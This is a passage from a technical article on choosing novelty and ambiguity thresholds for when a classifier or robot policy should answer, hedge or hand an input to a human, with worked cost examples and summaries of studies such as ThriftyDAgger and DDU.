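| | Ambiguity (A) | Expected regret (E) | Score at λ = 1/2 | Score at λ = 2/3 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried stroke | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar handwriting | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

At λ = 1/2 the system doesn't distinguish between the two inputs, and it doesn't need to, because an expert who always knows the label is equally useful for both. As the expert's advantage on ambiguous inputs shrinks, the input with unfamiliar handwriting takes priority.

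The theorem uses the true values of A and E, which a deployed model can only estimate. Paplhám and colleagues measured how far current estimates fall short of the ideal trade-offs (the "Pareto gap") and found that combining the estimates helped little. The theorem also covers only familiar inputs, so an unfamiliar input such as a shoe still needs the separate likelihood-ratio term.

### Three responses with different costs

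A system that can answer, hedge or hand over needs two boundaries, and the costs determine what each one depends on. The derivation below uses illustrative costs, which a builder would replace with their own. Each is expressed as a multiple of the cost of a wrong label on a familiar input.

| Response | Cost if the input is familiar | Cost if the input is foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | r on average | 5 |
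| Hedge | 0.1 | 2 |
| Hand-off | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Here r is the model's error rate on familiar inputs like this one. A hedged output costs a little on a familiar input because someone has to deal with two or three labels. It costs less than a plain answer on a foreign input because it at least shows some doubt. With p as the probability that the input is foreign, the expected costs are

answer = (1 − p)r + 5p

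hedge = 0.1(1 − p) + 2p = 0.1 + 1.9p

hand-off = 0.3

Hedging has a lower cost than a hand-off when 0.1 + 1.9p < 0.3, or p < 0.105. Neither cost includes the error rate r, so this boundary depends only on novelty, and a single novelty threshold can represent it exactly.

Answering is cheaper than hedging when

r < 0.1 − 3p/(1 − p)

For an input that is certainly familiar, the system should answer if its error rate is below 10%. The permitted error rate falls as p rises and reaches zero at p = 0.032. Above that value of p, the system should never answer, even if the model makes no mistakes on familiar inputs. The third comparison, between answering and handing over, never changes the decision, because answering costs at least 0.5 wherever handing over costs less than hedging.

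Now suppose that a builder sets each threshold as if the other score were zero. The system hands over when p exceeds 0.105, hedges when r exceeds 0.1 and otherwise answers. For an input with r = 0.02, the costs are:

| p | Answer | Hedge | Hand-off | Best response | Response under fixed thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.300 | Answer | Answer |
| 0.02 | 0.120 | 0.138 | 0.300 | Answer | Answer |
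| 0.05 | 0.269 | 0.195 | 0.300 | Hedge | Answer |
| 0.10 | 0.518 | 0.290 | 0.300 | Hedge | Answer |
| 0.20 | 1.016 | 0.480 | 0.300 | Hand-off | Hand-off |

When the probability p of a foreign input is 0.05, the fixed thresholds make the system answer at a cost of 0.269, although hedging would cost 0.195. The model is right 98% of the time on familiar inputs of this kind, but the 5% chance of a foreign input adds 0.25 to the cost of answering. At p = 0.10 the system still answers, and the difference in cost between answering and hedging is three times as large.

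The theorem of Franc and colleagues gives the boundary between answering and hedging, with hedging as the way to decline. Answering a foreign input costs 5 − 2 = 3 more than hedging on it, so the combined score is r + 3p/(1 − p) and its threshold is 0.1.

This combined score can't also decide when to hand over. Suppose one input is certainly familiar and has an error rate of 0.45, while another has an error rate of zero and a 13% chance of being foreign. Both have a combined score of 0.45. The system should hedge on the first, at a cost of 0.1, and hand over the second, because hedging on it would cost 0.35. So with these costs, the best rule uses two thresholds, one on p for handing over and one on the combined score for answering.

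Changing the assumptions can move either boundary. If the cost of hedging on a familiar input rises with ambiguity, say as 0.1 + 0.2r, the boundary between hedging and a hand-off comes to depend on r as well as p. An input with r = 0.5 should then go to a human once p exceeds 0.056.

The flat cost of 0.3 for a hand-off is also a simplification, since it assumes the human is equally reliable on every input. Suppose the human mishandles half of the foreign inputs, at the full cost of 5 each time. A hand-off then costs 0.3 + 2.5p. This is more than hedging costs at every value of p, so the system should never hand over. With these figures, a hand-off can be the best response only if the human handles at least two thirds of foreign inputs correctly.

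### When separate thresholds are good enough

The fixed thresholds add cost only on inputs that fall between them and the sloping boundary, so the average extra cost depends on how common those inputs are. If 5% of inputs have p = 0.05 and r = 0.02, the average extra cost is 0.0037 per input. If only 0.1% do, it is below 0.0001, too little to justify a more complicated rule.

Two separate thresholds are therefore reasonable when nearly every input is either clearly familiar or clearly unfamiliar. Many benchmarks meet this condition, as does a digit reader that receives only digits and photographs of clothing. A scanner that also receives faded ink, unusual paper and foreign numerals probably doesn't meet it.

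A builder can avoid most of the loss while keeping simple thresholds. The fixed rule goes wrong because it uses the same novelty threshold to decide when to hand over and when not to answer. A stricter version hands over when p exceeds 0.105, answers only when p is below 0.016 and r is below 0.05, and hedges otherwise. The combined-score rule would also answer wherever the stricter version does, so the stricter version's only mistake is to hedge too often. The largest possible loss on one input falls from 0.31 to about 0.05. The stricter version is also easy to explain to an auditor, who can see which limit an input exceeded.

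Separate thresholds also make sense when the builder doesn't know how to add the scores. The weight of 3 in the combined score applies to the odds that an input is foreign. DDU's novelty score is not on that scale, so adding three times its value to an error rate would be meaningless.

### What density leaves out

The odds that an input is foreign depend on three quantities:

p/(1 − p) = π/(1 − π) · (density in the foreign source) / (density in the familiar source)

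Feature density estimates only the last of these. The training data contain nothing about the foreign source, so the builder has to assume something about it.

Researchers usually assume that foreign inputs are spread evenly over the feature space. Their density is then constant, so ranking inputs by low familiar density gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood ratio. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that density is an optimal detector under this assumption. Lin and Gu (2023) show in *FLatS* that two popular feature-based scores, Mahalanobis distance and distance to the nearest neighbours, implicitly rely on the same assumption.

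They also give a simple case in which it fails. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and foreign inputs follow one with mean 0 and variance 0.01. The familiar density is highest at 0, but the foreign density there is ten times as high. At 1 the familiar density is lower, yet an input there is almost never foreign. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) lists as a falsehood the belief that density should be lower on foreign data.

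In the one-feature digit reader, the right response depends heavily on how foreign inputs are assumed to be distributed. The reader's 4s are centred on −2 and its 9s on 2, and a clear 9 has a density of 0.20. Suppose that 1% of inputs are foreign. If they are spread evenly between −10 and 10, the probability that a clear 9 is foreign is 0.25%, and the system can answer. If they are instead handwritten letters g that look like 9s, with features centred on 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability is 17%. Under the illustrative costs, the system should then hand over every clear 9, even though clear 9s have the best possible density score.

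The right novelty threshold also depends on the share of inputs that are foreign. If foreign inputs are evenly spread, the hand-off boundary of p = 0.105 corresponds to a novelty score of 5.45 when 1% of inputs are foreign, but 3.05 when 10% are. The hurried stroke scores 2.9, just below the second threshold. A threshold that was right at launch can therefore become wrong when the mix of inputs changes, even if the model and its scores stay the same.

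Experiments confirm that the best novelty score depends on which foreign inputs arrive. For networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best revealed one foreign dataset. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one network, the directions chosen for one foreign dataset worsened detection of two others, so a builder who does not know which inputs will arrive cannot choose the directions in advance.

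Franc and colleagues prove in their 2024 paper that this limit applies to all methods. Without assumptions about the data, no algorithm trained only on familiar inputs can be guaranteed to come close to the best rule, however many examples it has. A builder therefore has to either make an assumption about the data or supply some evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

One source of evidence is text that stands in for the foreign data, such as the Wikipedia text Lin and Gu used to detect requests that a dialogue system was not trained to handle. They scored each request by its distance to the training data minus a multiple of its distance to the Wikipedia text. With the true-positive rate fixed at 95%, the false-positive rate averaged 14.9% over four datasets, compared with 17.4% for the best score that used only familiar data.

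The substitute examples have to resemble the foreign inputs the system will receive. Narasimhan and colleagues trained a rule on CIFAR-100, with random web images as the foreign examples, and tested it on images of house numbers. Its average loss was 0.289, compared with 0.204 for a version trained only on familiar images. When the foreign training and test images came from the same source, the rule trained with foreign examples was the best method on five of seven datasets.

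Recorded inputs from the deployed system are usually better evidence, and they need no labels. The builder trains a second classifier to tell recorded inputs from training inputs, using equal numbers of each. Its output odds estimate d(x), which is how common x is in use divided by how common it is in the training data. The probability that x is foreign is then

p = 1 − (1 − π)/d(x)

If 10% of inputs in use are foreign and an input like x is 20% more common in use than in training, then p = 1 − 0.9/1.2 = 0.25. The formula for p is a rearrangement of the one Franc and colleagues use to estimate the likelihood ratio. They estimate π from the same data, which is possible if some familiar inputs have no foreign lookalikes, because d(x) falls to 1 − π for those inputs.

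The method assumes that the mix of familiar inputs has not changed. If a postal service opens a new district whose postcodes contain many 9s, d(x) rises for ordinary 9s and the formula treats some of them as foreign. A builder can check for this by getting labels for a small random sample of inputs with high p. If most of them are ordinary digits, the mix has shifted, and the estimate of p needs correcting before any threshold is applied to it.

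## Setting the thresholds within a budget of human time

Builders who cannot put a cost on each response usually know how many inputs their staff can review in a day. They can use that number to set the *false-alarm rate*, the share of familiar inputs that the system may flag as novel by mistake.

### Quantiles of held-out familiar data

A quantile is the value below which a given share of scores lies. If the novelty threshold is the 95% quantile of the scores of familiar inputs, the false-alarm rate will be about 5%. Setting the threshold this way requires no novel examples, but it doesn't measure how many novel inputs the system will catch.

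The familiar inputs should be held out from both the network and the density model. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest taking DDU's thresholds from the training set, but this makes the novelty threshold too strict, because a network tends to place the features of its training images closer to their classes than those of new images. The density model adds to the problem because its means and covariances come from those training features.

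The density model's part can be large even if the network treats old and new images alike. For a Gaussian class, the novelty score rises with the squared distance between an input's features and the class mean, scaled by the fitted covariance:

d² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ S_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

If the features really are Gaussian, with D features and N training images in the class, the average of d² is

training images: D(N − 1) / N

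new familiar images: D(N² − 1) / [N(N − D − 2)]

With 512 features and 5,000 training images per class, the average is 512 for training images and 571 for new familiar images. The 95% quantile for the training images is about 563, so a threshold set there would flag more than half of new familiar images instead of 5%. With 1,000 training images per class, the average for new familiar images rises to 1,054, and the system would flag nearly all of them.

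The following procedure avoids the problem:

1. Set aside n familiar inputs before training.
2. Compute the novelty score −log q(z) of each, so that a higher score means a less familiar input.
3. Choose the false-alarm rate α.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
5. Flag a new input as novel if its score is above the threshold.
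6. For the ambiguity threshold, do the same with softmax entropy, using only the held-out inputs that passed the novelty test and applying temperature scaling first.

With 1,000 held-out inputs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 951st score. The false-alarm rate then averages just under 5% if later familiar inputs come from the same source. Because any single held-out set may be unrepresentative, the true rate will usually lie between 3.7% and 6.4% with 1,000 inputs, but could be from about 2% to 10% with 100.

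### A threshold on the wrong side

It is easy to reverse a threshold by mistake. In the appendix to their paper, Mukhoti and colleagues write that every point with a density "lower than 99% quantile" should be treated as out-of-distribution. Taken literally, this rule would flag 99% of the training images. They presumably meant the density that 99% of the training images exceed, which is the 1% quantile of density, or the 99% quantile of novelty.

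The same appendix contains the code listing described earlier, which flags high densities instead of low ones, although the formal algorithm has the right direction. A reader who combines these instructions could end up with any of four rules:

| Threshold on log density | Side flagged | Familiar inputs flagged | Novel inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% quantile (correct) | Below | 1% | Most |
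| 99% quantile (text) | Below | 99% | Nearly all |
| 1% quantile | Above (listing) | 99% | Few |
| 99% quantile (text) | Above (listing) | 1% | Almost none |

The mistake in the last rule is the hardest to notice, because the system still flags 1% of familiar inputs, as its builder expects. But the digits it flags are the most typical ones, and it lets the shoes pass. Testing the rule on a few images of shoes and blank pages would reveal the mistake in a minute.

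### How many flagged inputs are novel

Suppose a digit reader receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 9,000 are clear, 800 are ambiguous and 200 are novel. Its detector catches 95% of the novel inputs and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Staff then receive

0.95 × 200 + 0.05 × 9,800 = 190 + 490 = 680 inputs

Only 28% of these are novel. If each hand-off takes a minute, the staff spend more than eleven hours a day on them, including eight hours on false alarms.

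Most hand-offs are false alarms because there are 49 familiar inputs for every novel one, not because the detector is poor. If the novelty scores of familiar and novel inputs follow bell curves of equal width, its detection and false-alarm rates correspond to an AUROC of 99%, which is better than DDU achieved in the tests described earlier.

Raising the threshold gives staff fewer false alarms but misses more novel inputs. Under the same assumption about the scores, the daily figures are:

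| False-alarm rate | Novel inputs caught | False alarms | Total hand-offs | Share novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 980 | 1,176 | 17% |
| 5% | 190 | 490 | 680 | 28% |
| 1% | 166 | 98 | 264 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 116 | 10 | 126 | 92% |

An office that can read 300 inputs a day could handle a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it would miss 34 novel inputs a day instead of 10. Sending every ambiguous input to staff as well would add about 790 hand-offs, far more than the novelty detector produces. This is a practical reason to hedge on ambiguous inputs when staff can't resolve them. The table assumes that clear and ambiguous inputs cause false alarms equally often, which is false when the two scores are confounded.

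### A robot with two triggers

Robots that learn from people face the same budget problem, but their hand-offs can last for many steps. In *imitation learning*, a robot learns a policy, the program that chooses its movements, from human demonstrations. Methods in the DAgger family also let the robot act and sometimes have a human take over. They add the human's movements to the training set, so each takeover is both a hand-off and a request for labels.

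Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, describe a method that lets the robot request takeovers within a budget. In a state s, which includes the robot's joint angles and the position of the object, the robot hands over control if

novelty(s) > δ_h or risk(s) > β_h

The novelty score comes from five policies, each trained on a different resampling of the demonstrations. It is the variance of the movements they output, averaged over the components of the movement. Like mutual information, it can miss an unfamiliar state if all five policies output similar movements.

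The risk score is one minus the estimated probability that the robot will complete the task from that state. A separate network learns this probability from recorded steps. Its target is 1 if the robot has reached the goal, and otherwise 0.9999 times the network's estimate for the next step. The estimate is unreliable in states unlike those the network has learned from. But the robot hands over to a human in every novel state, whatever the risk score, so the score matters only in familiar states. DDU's rule likewise uses entropy only for familiar inputs.

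Risk, however, differs from ambiguity. The robot often fails when a ring is wedged against the side of a peg, even though the situation is familiar and unambiguous. When it has two equally good routes around an obstacle, the situation is ambiguous but may carry almost no risk. The score counts failures from any cause, so it is closer to the total risk of the previous sections.

The conditions for returning control to the robot are stricter. The robot takes back control only when its proposed movement is close to the human's and its risk is below a second, lower threshold. With a single risk threshold, control could switch back and forth whenever the risk hovered around it.

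The user specifies only a budget α, the share of steps in which the robot should request help. The method then sets four thresholds:

| Threshold | Value |
|---|---|
| Novelty, to hand over | (1 − α) quantile over the states the robot has visited |
| Risk, to hand over | (1 − α) quantile over the same states |
| Risk, to return control | Median over the same states |
| Difference in movement, to return control | Average over states in which the human was in control |

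If each trigger gets the whole budget, the two together can exceed it. With a budget of α = 1%, the robot flags its most novel 1% of states and its riskiest 1%, which adds up to 2% if the two groups don't overlap. In a simulated task, Hoque and colleagues measured switching rates of 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk, a total of 1.94%, and called each rate approximately within the 1% budget.

A builder can prevent this by converting each state's novelty and risk to percentiles among the visited states, keeping the higher of the two, and setting a single threshold on that number. The share of those states that is flagged then matches the budget, however much the triggers overlap.

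### What the takeovers cost and achieved

In the simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and put it over a peg. Hoque and colleagues gave every method 30 demonstrations and then 10,000 steps of training with human takeovers. The three other methods they compared were SafeDAgger, which requests help when it predicts that the human would move differently; LazyDAgger, which adds a stricter condition for returning control to the robot; and HG-DAgger, in which the human watches constantly and decides when to step in.

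| Method | Takeovers in training | Steps under human control | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57% | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 60 | 2,555 | 49% | 12 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 87 | 936 | 49% | 18 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, both | 84 | 4,153 | 73% | 20 of 20 |

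By this count, the full method made 84 requests in 10,000 steps, or 0.84%, yet the human was in control for 42% of the time. The budget limits how often the robot asks but not how long each takeover lasts. Hoque and colleagues justify this by assuming that switching attention is the main burden. On the totals above, ThriftyDAgger used less human time than SafeDAgger only if each switch took the human longer than about ten steps. LazyDAgger used less human time than ThriftyDAgger however long a switch took, but it produced a worse policy.

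Removing either trigger lowered the success rate by 24 percentage points, which is good evidence for using both. ThriftyDAgger's lead over HG-DAgger is harder to interpret, because ThriftyDAgger collected more than twice as many human movements. The amount of data does not explain everything, though, since the risk-only version collected far more than the novelty-only version and did no better.

On a second simulated task, stacking one block on another, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without human help in 52% of attempts and HG-DAgger in 56%. The novelty-only version of ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 31% and the risk-only version in 8%. Hoque and colleagues also had a surgical robot route a cable around four pegs, using only camera images. The robot succeeded without help in 12 of 15 attempts after training with ThriftyDAgger and 10 of 15 after training with HG-DAgger, a difference that could easily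 be due to chance. With human help, it succeeded every time with both methods.

Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots at once. Between requests they played a card-matching game, which stood in for work that needs concentration. A chime announced each request, and robots that needed help at the same time had to queue.

| Average per participant | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
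|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Tasks the robots completed | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Steps a robot spent idle | 38.4 | 37.1 | 25.8 |

Under HG-DAgger, participants had to watch the robots constantly and could not play, and the robots completed 5.1 tasks. Participants rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more demanding and frustrating than the other two methods.

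SafeDAgger used a recommended threshold that marks about 20% of states as unsafe, while ThriftyDAgger had a target of 1%. Some of SafeDAgger's poor results may therefore come from a threshold that allowed too many requests, rather than from the signal that triggered them. A fairer test would give every method the same number of requests.

### Agents that ask too late

Later experiments compared triggers at equal request rates, with disappointing results. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. The coin was always at the far right of the training levels, so the agent learned to run right. When they moved the coin, the agent often jumped over it and carried on to the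 wall.

Trinh and colleagues let this agent ask for help from a second agent, which they had trained on the changed levels. To decide when it should ask, they tried five scores based on its action probabilities, including their entropy and the highest probability. They recorded each score on ordinary training levels and used percentiles of the recorded values as thresholds.

On 1,000 changed levels, all five triggers improved on playing without help, and none was clearly better than the others. The agent asked for help in almost exactly the planned share of steps, which makes budgeting easier but also suggests that moving the coin had hardly changed the scores. The agent rarely asked when it met the coin in an unexpected place. It made most of its requests at the far wall, after it had passed the coin.

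They then tried a novelty score, Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and measures how far a new input falls from the centre. It barely improved on the action-based triggers when applied to the game images, but did better when applied to the agent's internal features. The internal features led to requests throughout the level, but these were unrelated to the coin's position.

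Asking at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat the action-based triggers and did about as well as the best novelty score. Random requests were useful because many came early, when the expert could still steer the agent towards the coin.

To find out what a better trigger could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained two help policies directly on the changed levels, which a builder could not normally do. Both did far better than any other trigger. The policy given the game images asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's features asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4% of steps, against 6.1% when it was present) and tended to ask near ledges. The features apparently contained no usable information about the coin, so no threshold on a score computed from them could make the agent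 ask at the right moment.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 23 methods and 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. They subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward for each step the expert controlled, and averaged the results over several penalty sizes.

They also chose a threshold without using data from the new environment. They trained a deliberately weak version of the agent and had it rehearse on familiar tasks, with the full agent acting as the expert. They tried every tenth percentile of the weak agent's confidence scores as a threshold and kept the one that earned the highest reward. The rehearsal is realistic only if the weak agent struggles about as much as the full agent will in the new environment, so the builder needs a rough estimate of the full agent's performance there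 in advance.

No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and in several, asking at random again beat more elaborate methods. Triggers based on the agent's action scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

Danesh and colleagues then replaced parts of each method to find what limited its performance. Choosing the threshold with full knowledge of the new environment made little difference in most cases. Replacing the trigger itself with one trained in the new environment gave large gains in 10 of the 19. The main weakness was therefore the scores, so adjusting the threshold is unlikely to fix a trigger that does no better than asking at random.

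Training the agent to ask is an alternative when suitable tasks are available. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) rewarded a language-model agent for well-judged questions. The trained agent asked fewer needless questions and missed fewer necessary ones. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software engineering tasks.

### Novelty scores for robot policies

Vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, are much larger than the networks in ThriftyDAgger, so training several to measure disagreement is expensive. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, compute a novelty score from the features of a single trained policy:

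u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

Z contains the features of the training observations, and k measures the similarity between features on a scale from 0 to 1. K contains the similarities between the features in Z, and λ is a small constant. The score is near 0 for an observation like those in training and near 1 for one far from all of them. The calculation needs no labels and doesn't change the policy.

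Keller and colleagues tested the score on ten simulated household tasks with 50 starting positions each. Before a task began, they referred the most novel starting positions to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human. They rated the order of referral on a scale where random order scores 0 and the best order in hindsight scores 1.

| Basis for referral | All tasks together | Within each task |
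|---|---|---|
| Novelty, from the policy's action features | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Novelty, from its image and language features | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Disagreement between two policies | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Number of training demonstrations for the task | 0.52 | Not applicable |

The single-policy scores worked as well as the disagreement between two policies and took a fraction of the computing time. But a count of the demonstrations for each task did equally well, so the scores mainly identified tasks on which the policy had little training. Within a task, they were only slightly better than chance. This was partly because, by that stage of training, 44% of the variation in success was between repeated runs from the same starting position.

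When Keller and colleagues disturbed the inputs, the action-feature score reached 0.46 within tasks. Referral helped most when the wrist camera went dark, because the original policy then succeeded 0% of the time and the stronger policy 50%. Image noise raised the novelty score without harming performance, and when something hid the target object, the stronger policy did 9 percentage points worse than the original. Referring the most novel inputs will therefore use part of the budget on cases that need no help or that the helper handles no better. The gains may also be inflated, because Keller and colleagues had trained the stronger policy on the same kinds of disturbance.

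All these referrals happened before the robot moved. The scores could also detect disturbances during a task, with an average AUROC of about 80% in the 50 steps after each disturbance. Keller and colleagues caution that this does not show that an alarm would come before a failure, or that acting on it would help.

### False alarms and late alarms during a task

A robot checks its scores many times during a task, so false alarms can interrupt most tasks even when the rate per step is low. At 1% per step, a task of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if the steps were independent. Successive scores are usually similar, which lowers this figure, but a builder should still set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate per task.

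*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold by recording the highest novelty score in each of a set of successful runs and taking a quantile of these maxima. If the threshold is the 95% quantile, about 5% of successful runs will trigger an alarm. *FailureSpot* (2026) also calibrates on held-out successful runs, but varies the threshold during the task because normal scores vary too.

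An alarm can also come too late to help. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured this by saving the state of a simulated robot at regular intervals and restarting it many times from each saved point. In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 had any point from which the robot would probably have succeeded by carrying on. Adding a scripted recovery movement, backing away and trying again, raised the number to 34. In the other 32, neither response would probably have worked, even with a perfectly timed alarm.

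Stopping the robot and starting again is always possible, but it wastes the attempt if the alarm was false. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated that even a detector that spotted every failure immediately could have a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3% before needless restarts wasted more than early stops saved. A monitor tuned to a nominal 5% false-alarm rate did worse than never intervening.

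The acceptable false-alarm rate is roughly proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that fail, so if a policy fails half as often, the acceptable rate also falls by about half. A threshold that was worth using on an early version of a robot may therefore do more harm than good on an improved one.

### When to recompute the thresholds

Every retraining requires new thresholds because it changes the features and therefore the scale of the novelty score. Keller and colleagues refit their score whenever the policy or its demonstrations change, and ThriftyDAgger recomputes its thresholds after every episode. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) finds that a fixed uncertainty threshold doesn't suit a policy that is still learning. If only the temperature changes, only the entropy threshold needs to be reset.

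Zhao and colleagues also adjust the threshold after each takeover. If the human begins by reversing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late, so they lower the threshold. If the robot would have moved as the human did, the request probably came too early, so they raise it. This method learns only from takeovers, so it cannot lower a threshold that is so high that the robot never asks. A builder should therefore also review some runs in which the robot did not ask.

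Changes in staffing are a simpler reason to move a threshold. Hoque and colleagues suggest a smaller budget at night, when fewer people are available.

ThriftyDAgger takes its quantiles from all the states the robot has visited, whether familiar or not. This keeps the number of requests steady, but it can hide a rise in novel inputs. Suppose the digit reader's novel inputs rise from 200 to 1,000 a day, out of the same total of 10,000. A threshold fixed on held-out familiar data would catch 950 of the novel inputs, and hand-offs would rise from 680 to 1,400. A threshold recomputed from recent inputs to keep hand-offs at 680 would catch only about 660 of the novel inputs, with no visible change in the workload.

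Keeping the threshold from the held-out data and watching the number of hand-offs is safer. Chance alone moves a daily total of 680 by about 25 in either direction, so a total above 760 justifies examining a sample of the flagged inputs. If they are a new kind of familiar input, the builder should add some to the held-out set and recompute the threshold. If they are novel, the office needs more staff time or a retrained model, because raising the threshold would only make the system flag fewer of them.

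The budget should keep some human time in reserve in case conditions change. In a pilot reported in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learning agent could ask a language model for advice a limited number of times. It used nearly all its requests before the environment changed, and made fewer than two on average afterwards.

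## When the scores are confounded

The novelty detector in the previous section raised 490 false alarms a day, on the assumption that clear and ambiguous digits trigger them equally often. The same total could come from 1% of the 9,000 clear digits and 50% of the 800 ambiguous ones (90 + 400 = 490). The false-alarm rate over all familiar inputs would still be 5% and the staff would still receive 680 inputs a day, so nobody could tell from these figures that the system sends half of the ambiguous digits to the wrong place.

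The scores in this example are *confounded*, because the novelty score also responds to ambiguity. When the detector wrongly flags a clear digit, a clerk can read it, which wastes only a minute. When it flags a hurried stroke that could be a 4 or a 9, a clerk who sees only the stroke has to guess. If 4 and 9 are equally likely, 400 guesses a day produce about 200 wrong digits, whereas the hedge "4 or 9" would have been right for all 400. A detector that flagged 5% of both clear and ambiguous digits would send the clerk only 40 of these strokes a day, causing about 20 errors.

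Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the detector then misses more novel inputs. Suppose it flags 1% of clear inputs, 50% of ambiguous ones and 95% of novel ones, and each group's novelty scores follow a bell curve of the same width. The average ambiguous input then scores closer to the novel inputs than to the clear ones. A threshold high enough to flag only 5% of ambiguous inputs would catch only half of the novel ones, and the detector would miss 100 novel inputs a day instead of 10.

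### Softmax entropy is arbitrary on novel inputs

Training adjusts a network until it gives good label probabilities on the training images. Its behavior on other images hardly affects the training loss, so two networks can agree on every digit but respond quite differently to an image of a shoe.

In the one-feature digit reader, the 4s are centred on z = −2 and the 9s on z = 2. In network 1, the log odds of a 9 are 4z everywhere. Network 2 is identical up to z = 5, but its log odds then fall to 0 by z = 8. Fewer than one training image in 1,000 lies beyond z = 5, so both networks fit the data almost equally well.

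| Input | Entropy in network 1 | Entropy in network 2 | Mutual information of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried stroke (z = 0) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Shoe (z = 8) | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.31 bits |

Network 1 labels the shoe a 9 with near certainty, while network 2 splits its probability between 4 and 9. A builder who trains only one network cannot tell from the digits which behaviour it will have.

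The theorem of Mukhoti and colleagues about ensemble members implies that this inconsistency is unavoidable wherever an ensemble's disagreement works as a novelty score. Some members must have lower entropy on the input with more disagreement, by at least the extra disagreement minus the difference in predictive entropy. Here the disagreement is 0.31 bits higher on the shoe than on the stroke, and the predictive entropies are 0.81 bits for the shoe and 1 bit for the stroke. At least one network's entropy must therefore be at least 0.12 bits lower on the shoe than on the stroke. For network 1, it is a full bit lower.

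Mukhoti and colleagues showed the effect with five networks trained on points along a line. The labels conflicted around −4 and 4, and there were no training points between −2 and 2. All five networks had high entropy where the labels conflicted. Where there were no training points, their entropies ranged from low to high.

The same problem limits detection on images. Mukhoti and colleagues trained three kinds of network on Dirty-MNIST and used softmax entropy to tell pictures of clothing from digits. All three had an AUROC of 83% to 84%, which means that if you pick a digit and a clothing picture at random, the digit will have the higher entropy about one time in six. The networks' calibration errors on digits were only 2.1 to 2.3 percentage points, so good calibration on familiar inputs is no evidence that entropy will detect novel ones.

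Few researchers tested for this confusion, so it was easy to overlook. Mukhoti and colleagues checked ten papers on uncertainty and foreign-input detection from 2016 to 2020. Only two tried mutual information as a detection score, and none examined whether ambiguous familiar inputs might be mistaken for foreign ones.

### Feature collapse hides novelty from both scores

When features collapse, the shoe has features like those of a 7. The softmax layer and the density model use the same features, so both scores match those of an ordinary 7. The system confidently answers "7", and no threshold on either score can catch the error.

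The three networks trained on Dirty-MNIST differed greatly in how well their feature density detected clothing:

| Network | AUROC of feature density | AUROC of softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, a small network from the 1990s | 71.4% | 84.2% |
| VGG-16 | 89.0% | 84.0% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 99.9% | 83.0% |

For LeNet, the density score is worse than the entropy score it should improve on. The networks also differ in size and depth, so this comparison alone doesn't show that preserving distances caused the difference. Mukhoti and colleagues provide a little more evidence with a second test, in which they added spectral normalisation to VGG-16 and trained it on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC on house numbers rose only from 89.3% to 89.6%. They conclude that residual connections, which VGG-16 lacks, probably matter more.

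Even a suitable architecture does not guarantee that a density score will detect novel inputs reliably. On ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from outside the training classes, chosen because networks tend to label them confidently, DDU's density score reached 59% with a ResNet-50 and 63% with a wider network, while softmax entropy was at chance with both networks.

Overlapping densities do not prove that features have collapsed. In the one-feature reader, a clear 4 and a clear 9 have the same density, but their features are −2 and 2. A shoe could also have a density typical of digits at a point where few digits of any one kind lie, and a different density model might then separate it from them. If the shoe has the same features as a real 7, only a different network or a score computed from the image itself can separate the two.

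### Ambiguous inputs lie between class centres

DUQ, the single-network method that measures distance to class centres, makes the opposite mistake. For each class c it computes a similarity

K_c(x) = exp(−d_c(x)² / 2σ²)

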